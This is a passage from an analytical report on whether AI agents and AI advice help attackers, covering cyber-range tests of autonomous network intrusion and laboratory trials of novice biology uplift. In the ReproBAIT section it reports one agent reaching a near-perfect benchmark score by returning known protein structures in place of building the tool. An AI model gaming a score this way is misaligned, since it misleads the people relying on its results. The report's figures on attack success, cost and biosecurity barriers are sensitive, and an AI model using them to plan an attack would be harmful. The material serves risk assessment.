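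Johnston and colleagues report that the agent Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI. This is awkward for the sceptics, because skilled staff with access to both would have little reason to switch if unreliable execution were worth less than good advice. The comparison is imperfect, because Codex can also answer questions and OpenAI's employees have an obvious interest in using their own product. The finding also comes from digital work, where an expert can often check the result quickly, so it gives no reason to expect the same preference from a novice whose project depends on laboratory work.

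## Simulated network attacks

An intruder has to complete many steps in order to take over a company's computer network. Control of one machine is useful mainly because it gives access to the next, so an intruder who gets stuck halfway may gain little. The sceptics' argument is about projects of this kind. Researchers can watch an agent attempt one on a cyber range, or simulated network, without harming anybody. The agent gets a goal and some starting access, but no help. If a step fails, the agent has to notice and find another way, or the run ends.

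The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has built a series of these ranges. Between April and November 2026, the best result on them went from three successes in ten attempts on a weakly defended network to twelve in twelve on a much better secured one.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73% of expert-level exercises that test one skill at a time.

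Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The three full runs account for 96 of the 220 steps in that average, so the other seven runs stopped after about 18 steps each. The same calculation for two other models shows how little the average reveals about the chance of finishing:

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions | Average in unfinished runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
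| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 18 |

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6, and its typical unfinished run stopped slightly earlier than Opus's, but it completed the attack once and Opus never did (CAISI, 2026). Someone trying to prevent attacks should care more about that one run than about the averages.

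The number of steps is also a poor measure of the work done. According to TechInformed, the steps are checkpoints, and the later ones need longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended a run, a 30% completion rate would require 96% success at each step, and the unfinished runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs lasted until about step 18, which is consistent with the hardest steps coming late.

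### What three in ten means for an attacker

If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three attempts, 83% in five, and 97% in ten.

Assuming that attempts are independent is more reasonable here than it was for METR's horizons. METR's success rates average over many tasks, some of which an agent can always do and some of which it never can. Mythos Preview's ten attempts were all at the same network, starting from the same state, so the 30% is an estimate for one particular project. The estimate is rough, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would then be between 30% and over 99%.

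The 30% also applies only to that network. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the equipment. Ten more attempts might not have helped someone whose target resembled Cooling Tower.

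A real network doesn't go back to its original state after a failed attempt. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would eventually succeed 59% of the time if each failure carried a 30% chance of being stopped for good, and 98% of the time if that risk were 1%.

However, a failed attempt can make progress that a later attempt can use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that used the progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker who can do this does not have to start over after every failure, so counting only complete runs understates what several partial runs can achieve together.

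### Token budgets and stalled runs

AISI stopped each run on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. Some of the seven unfinished runs may have failed because the agent ran out of tokens rather than because it made an error it couldn't repair. Such failures wouldn't support the argument from unreliability, which is about errors, and an attacker can raise the limit by paying for more tokens.

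A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If a model at that price succeeded three times in ten, each success would cost an average of $283, including the failed runs. Open-weight models were cheaper, at an estimated $46 a run for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts wouldn't help if they all got stuck at the same point.

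GLM-5.2, for example, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI notes that such a record cannot show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost the ability to plan and carry on. The sceptics' argument applies only to the second case. If the model lacked the skill, its advice on that step would presumably have been poor too, and a person relying on it would have got stuck at the same point.

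Later models stalled less. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By July, according to CAISI, the best models were completing The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts and averaging 28.5 of its 32 steps. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to all 32 steps on average.

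### The institute's estimates of progress

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using tasks that each test a narrow skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the beginning of a faster trend.

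The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a weaker point, because only six of them take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. It timed people on just over a third of all its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

The token limit matters even more on these tasks than on the ranges. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time within the limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the best models because they hardly ever fail.

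Mythos Preview was close to perfect on isolated hacking tasks of 8 to 12 hours, but its newer version completed a 20-hour attack only six times in ten. Opus 4.6 shows a similar gap. METR estimated its horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, which on METR's curve implies about a 40% chance of completing a 20-hour task. At that rate, ten failures in a row on The Last Ones would happen less than 1% of the time. The horizon estimate was very uncertain, and software tasks differ from network attacks, but both comparisons suggest, as the sceptics would expect, that linking dependent steps was harder for these models than the total length of the work would predict.

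### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak route that AISI had planted for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find and use a route that nobody planted.

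AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the median times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
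| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the network, because AISI was building it, not attacking it.

Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour of work, and the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, which many criminal groups could afford. These figures cover only the use of the model. A real attacker would also have to choose a target, gain initial access to its network and avoid having their account closed.

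Twelve successes in twelve runs do not show that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get this result about one time in twenty. But even 78% would be far too high to support the argument that errors make agents useless for long attacks, at least in a network like this one.

The jump from no successes to nothing but successes is harder to interpret. If random slips had caused all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, raising its chance of finishing from, for example, 10% to 80% would mean cutting the error rate per step about tenfold. That is a large improvement for one generation of models, but it may have happened, because small differences on single steps add up over a long chain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares the same two generations on individual hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks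 and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. With an 85% chance of success on each step, a model would complete a chain of twenty steps only 4% of the time.

The way the Astra models worked suggests another explanation. According to Constantin, AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before. An agent that works like this can find out why a step failed and recover. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unable to find a route through a network where nobody had left one. AISI also thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures do not prove it lacked the ability.

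### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A member of the public who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out the same attack would first have to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals can compound as errors do, because a long attack requires the agent to comply at many points and it may refuse at any of them.

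A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other login details, but according to Thesis9 they were in effect attackers who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after the intruder had got in, so none of these three ranges shows how often an agent can complete an attack from the outside. An attacker who buys or steals access from somebody else can skip the initial break-in.

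Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This leaves less to search and keep track of, which makes an attack easier, but it also leaves fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access during the test, which probably made their work harder.

The most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody monitored or responded to alerts. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once somebody began looking for them, or do real damage to a working company. The earlier ranges also lacked defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

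Defenders facing an agent that rarely fails have to act while the attack is under way, so the attack's speed matters a great deal. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting them out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have an 11% chance of finishing before that happened. The chance would be 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 76% at the speed of its best run. At their median speeds, GPT-6.2 Astra would be about four times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to finish in time, even if it were no better at hiding.

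Some evidence suggests that agents have not become better at avoiding detection. When Irregular tested evasion separately from other skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Over the same generation, models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time, but that range hardly tests evasion. A high success rate when nobody is watching for intruders may therefore be a poor guide to success against an alert company. RAND recommends that tests of AI hacking include active defenders.

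Other omissions make the results understate what the models can do. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound and expects that the models can do more than the range required of them. Nobody helped the models during the runs, whereas a skilled attacker could step in when an agent got stuck.

### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, reached a less alarming conclusion with a different set of simulated networks. It tested agents on two stages of an attack. In the first, an agent looked for flaws in 15 real web applications, which are a common way into a company. In the second, it started with a way into one of eight simulated company networks and tried to take over as many of the important machines as it could. Most of the 156 machines in those networks were decoys or led nowhere, as many do in a real company.

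The researchers ran each agent three times, in June 2026 or earlier. The first figure in each pair below is the average success rate over the three runs, and the second counts a task as solved if any of the three succeeded:

| Agent | Web applications | Company networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16% / 28% | 32% / 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 15% / 26% | 15% / 22% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code | 12% / 21% | 13% / 20% |
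| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 8% / 18% | 12% / 20% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 8% / 15% | 11% / 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code | 3% / 8% | 6% / 12% |

Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs on the company networks, and the researchers left those out of its score.

The results varied a lot from run to run. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws in the web applications at least once, but it found 14 of those in only one run, and its average implies that it found only five in all three. On one machine it failed in one run and succeeded in another by taking a different approach. A patient attacker would benefit from this variation, but only on some tasks. In three attempts at the company networks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% of the tasks at least once. It would have solved 68% if every task had the same 32% chance of success on each run. As METR found with GPT-5, it could solve some tasks but not others,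 and repeating the ones it couldn't solve would have wasted money.

Agents also failed in ways that fit the argument from unreliability. After taking over a machine, they often didn't search it for the information they needed to reach the next one, so the attack stalled even though they had completed the difficult part. They spent much of their effort on machines with no weakness to exploit. In the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. On average, each further interaction cut its success rate by about a quarter.

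A novice with good advice might have avoided the first of these mistakes. An adviser could have given them an easy rule at the start, which is to search whatever they had just gained access to before moving on. When the researchers told the agents about the specific weaknesses in each target, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16% to 33% on the web applications and from 32% to 46% on the company networks. Knowing the weaknesses removed a good part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed at more than half of the tasks.

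Some of the networks had defences, including antivirus software and a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious behaviour. When antivirus software blocked the agents, they could often adapt and quickly regain their foothold. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. An attentive security team would have had several chances to catch them. This is the best evidence in either series that clumsiness limits agents even when they know how to attack.

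AgentCyberRange and Zero Energy tested different models under different limits, so their results do not really contradict each other. AgentCyberRange stopped every run after two hours and allowed 150 actions on the web applications and 500 on the company networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so it would have failed all twelve runs with a two-hour limit. GPT-5.5, the best agent in AgentCyberRange, had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI gave it a far larger budget. Nobody has published results for either Astra model on AgentCyberRange, and the success rates from June are unlikely to still hold.

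The findings on noise and on getting in from outside are less clearly out of date. Zero Energy tested neither, and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that the noise problem may have persisted.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are and what protection they need. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, alongside the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Thesis9 reports that the card rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

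A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support the rating. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion, because the models had to find their own route through a well-secured network.

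The strength of that support depends on what counts as a hardened target. Zero Energy followed many recommended defensive practices but had no staff to respond to an attack. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular tested the older Astra model, but that model also solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The two assessments are easiest to reconcile if Zero Energy is harder to attack than an ordinary company's network but easier than the best-protected ones.

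The criterion also has no minimum success rate. A model that could carry out such an attack once in twenty attempts would arguably meet it, so the rating alone does not show how reliable the model is. For the sceptics' argument, the twelve successes in twelve attempts are stronger evidence than the "Critical" rating.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help. OpenAI gives approved security specialists a version that refuses fewer requests, but still monitors their use. Open-weight models have no such protection once people have downloaded them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks that AISI and CAISI set it in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's June models, on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither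 completed AISI's hardest range.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its newer results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same. If the gap also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, then between March and June 2027 anyone will become able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy.

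## Laboratory trials of biological assistance

AI has mainly been an adviser in biology because most biological work needs a person at a laboratory bench, whereas an agent can carry out a whole network attack on computers. Trials of biological assistance are therefore the most direct evidence on information uplift, which sceptics consider more dangerous than agents acting on their own. In the largest of these trials, AI advice helped novices much less than experts had predicted, partly because much of the advice was wrong.

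### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

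Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

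The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

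| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

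Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one with eight people and one with ten. The first found no evidence that AI helped. The second's results favoured AI, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

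### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% completion rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The main result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It does not rule out harm either, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

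The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that results on one task informed the estimates for the others. The model accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.69 and 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

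If the internet group's 6.6% is the right baseline, a ratio of 1.32 is an information uplift of about two percentage points, and the ratio at the top of the range is an uplift of about nine points. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices in the laboratory a little.

Success at one task was linked to success at others. People had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at the other two core tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were nearly two and three times as high, respectively, probably because the same capable people succeeded at several tasks. Multiplying average success rates would therefore underestimate how many novices can complete the whole sequence.

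Even those who finished had not shown that they could carry out such a project alone. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without combining them into one project. On the other hand, they had only 156 hours. In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors also points out that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Using AI more might not have helped, though, since heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

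### Why novices gained more on a computer

AI helped novices far more when all the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and exercises from eight sets of biosecurity-related tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, and their odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests the experts took, although the experts had at most half an hour per question.

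Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between this study and Active Site's. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by four in the laboratory, about 17 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks instead of four.

The need for hands-on work doesn't explain the results for individual tasks very well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes manual skill and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. It didn't seem to help at all with assembling DNA, even though that involves more work that a model can do on a computer. Still, written advice clearly left something out, because both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

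The number of steps may explain part of the difference. Most of Zhang and colleagues' tests had short answers, while a laboratory task could take many steps over several days. But AI could also help a great deal with longer work. On one programming exercise, novices averaged 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. On a long virology exercise, the scores were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the internet group already had most of the information a model could have provided.

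The relative benefit of good advice can grow over a series of stages. Someone who is 10% more likely to succeed at each of three independent stages is 33% more likely to complete all three. But if the advice is wrong at a stage the others depend on, the gains at the others are wasted.

The two studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and how they measured success. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests directly with those from laboratory work. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would help show where advice stops being useful.

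AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which covers AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings are compatible with Active Site's, because writing a feasible plan is an early stage of the work and some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without any AI.

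### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published a reanalysis of Active Site's trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They used the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find where people had gone wrong. They concentrated on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a part of the DNA task that needs no laboratory skill.

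The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56, or 21%, went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and used the wrong ones in the laboratory. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical work, and 12 of them (41%) did.

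That 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as actually did.

Many of the wrong choices came from the models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group, but those requests were no more likely to be correct.

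Participants also had a good way to check whether they had succeeded, because they could send their DNA for testing and get a result within a day. Some of those using the wrong pieces may never have had anything worth sending. But even after a clear failure, they would not have known which of their earlier choices was wrong, and 27 people were still using the wrong pieces when they gave up or ran out of time.

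This finding weakens the premise, at least for novices, that a person working from advice catches and fixes more mistakes than an agent does. Model unreliability therefore reduces both information uplift and execution uplift.

It also means that information uplift should grow as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and cope much better with poorly written questions. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

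Evidence from such trials is still scarce. Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. Before releasing Beam, the company ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Beam helped less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial compared two models and did not measure information uplift.

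### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that many people's main reassurance about biological weapons is largely misplaced. The reassurance is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot simply get from a chatbot. All three work at SecureBio, and their article draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

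Jia and colleagues mainly argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a full procedure in the right order and recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to find the cause of an undocumented failure, can take years, they think. They accept that these last two skills are real barriers for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones.

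The argument that the basic skills are common is based on the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. But most of these graduates and competitors had teachers and a working laboratory, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone learning alone and in secret.

Active Site's trial is better evidence on that question because its participants had no teacher. Over half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This supports SecureBio's view of basic skills. Only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks, but this is weaker evidence against that view than it seems, because the reanalysis shows that many participants failed at a choice that needed no manual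 skill.

In the strongest version of the argument that skill is a barrier, each basic technique is easy to learn, but it is hard to get a long series of procedures to work together and to find out what went wrong when they don't. Jia and colleagues say those skills can take years to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, but that the need for expertise and physical work still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study with inexperienced staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Past weapons projects are the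 usual historical evidence for this view.

The two sides disagree mainly about which skills a dangerous project needs, and less about how hard each skill is. SecureBio has the better argument about basic laboratory skills, which look like a weak barrier. Diagnosing unfamiliar failures looks like a stronger barrier, but AI may weaken it most. Much of an expert's judgement can in principle be written down, though it rarely is, and AISI already found models more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also corrected major errors in their answers more often when they had access to AI.

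### Agents that do biological work themselves

Some biological work happens entirely on computers, and agents can already do parts of it on their own. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published a test of whether agents could rebuild specialised biological software from a description. Some developers keep such software private to protect its commercial value or to prevent misuse. As AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains, keeping it private is less useful if an agent can recreate it from what its developers have published.

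*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on four models could rebuild three published tools. The agents received each tool's training data and either the full paper about it or only the abstract. They had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. Each model made three attempts per tool with the full paper and three with only the abstract, 72 in all. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool's performance on one main measure as a percentage of the original's.

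All four agents matched the simplest tool, which designs molecules. On the second tool, which designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper, while the others averaged between 77% and 92%. A score above 100% means that the agent had tuned its tool for that measure, not that the tool was better overall. Each attempt cost an average of $13 for the first tool and $19 for the second.

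No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, which generates protein structures. Claude Opus 5's three attempts with the full paper scored 7%, 60% and 1%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best score over the average, because someone copying a tool would try several times and keep the best result. An attempt cost $31 on average, so several would be affordable.

Keeping the best result works only if the score is reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on the complex tool by returning known structures instead of building software to generate new ones. Even Opus 5's two best attempts produced an unnaturally narrow range of structures. A novice who looked only at the scores would have kept one of GPT-5.6 Sol's fake results, but an expert could have found the problem by inspecting the output.

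These results may understate what agents can do with more resources. When the researchers ran the complex tool's original code under the same limits, it scored zero, so 12 hours may have been too short. The results for the protein-sequence tool may instead overstate agents' ability, because 17 of the 24 attempts showed signs that the model had memorized details of the original during training.

Agents do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely made the right choice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. One-sentence hints were enough to show that the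 models had the necessary knowledge. An expert who can give such hints would therefore get much more from these agents than a novice would.

Other tests also show that agents are much less dependable over a whole design than their answers to separate questions would suggest. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that agents matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models tested by AISI had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a DNA construct from start to finish.

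Automated laboratories could eventually let agents do the physical work too. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the full cycle, in which an AI proposes an experiment, learns from the result and revises its idea, is "still often anecdotal". An AI can generate huge numbers of candidate answers in mathematics because checking each one takes almost no time or money, whereas biological tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. The results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

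An unreliable agent can still succeed when a laboratory can test many of its candidates at once. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a project in which Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 (8%) bound their target. At that rate, 28 independent tests would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The project suited an unreliable agent because each design was separate and the test showed clearly whether it worked.

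### Comparing advice with delegation

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some people to follow AI advice and others to hand the same harmful or risky project to an AI agent. That comparison would directly test the sceptics' claim.

Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest, because it also tested AI models without human help. The models alone often beat the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with AI scored 0.25. Of the novices, 83% tried to verify the models' answers. But those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that novices sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

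This is the opposite of what would support the sceptics' argument, at least for questions that a model can answer in a single response. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, novices with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21, so human involvement sometimes helped. None of these comparisons involved an agent working through a long project, where a person might have more chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

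A trial outside biology suggests that people who delegate work to AI may be less able to find faults in it later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 software developers. Those who used AI understood the work less well afterwards, except when they had used it for explanations instead of delegating to it. But the trial measured understanding, not whether people completed a project, and an attacker may not care about learning if the agent succeeds.

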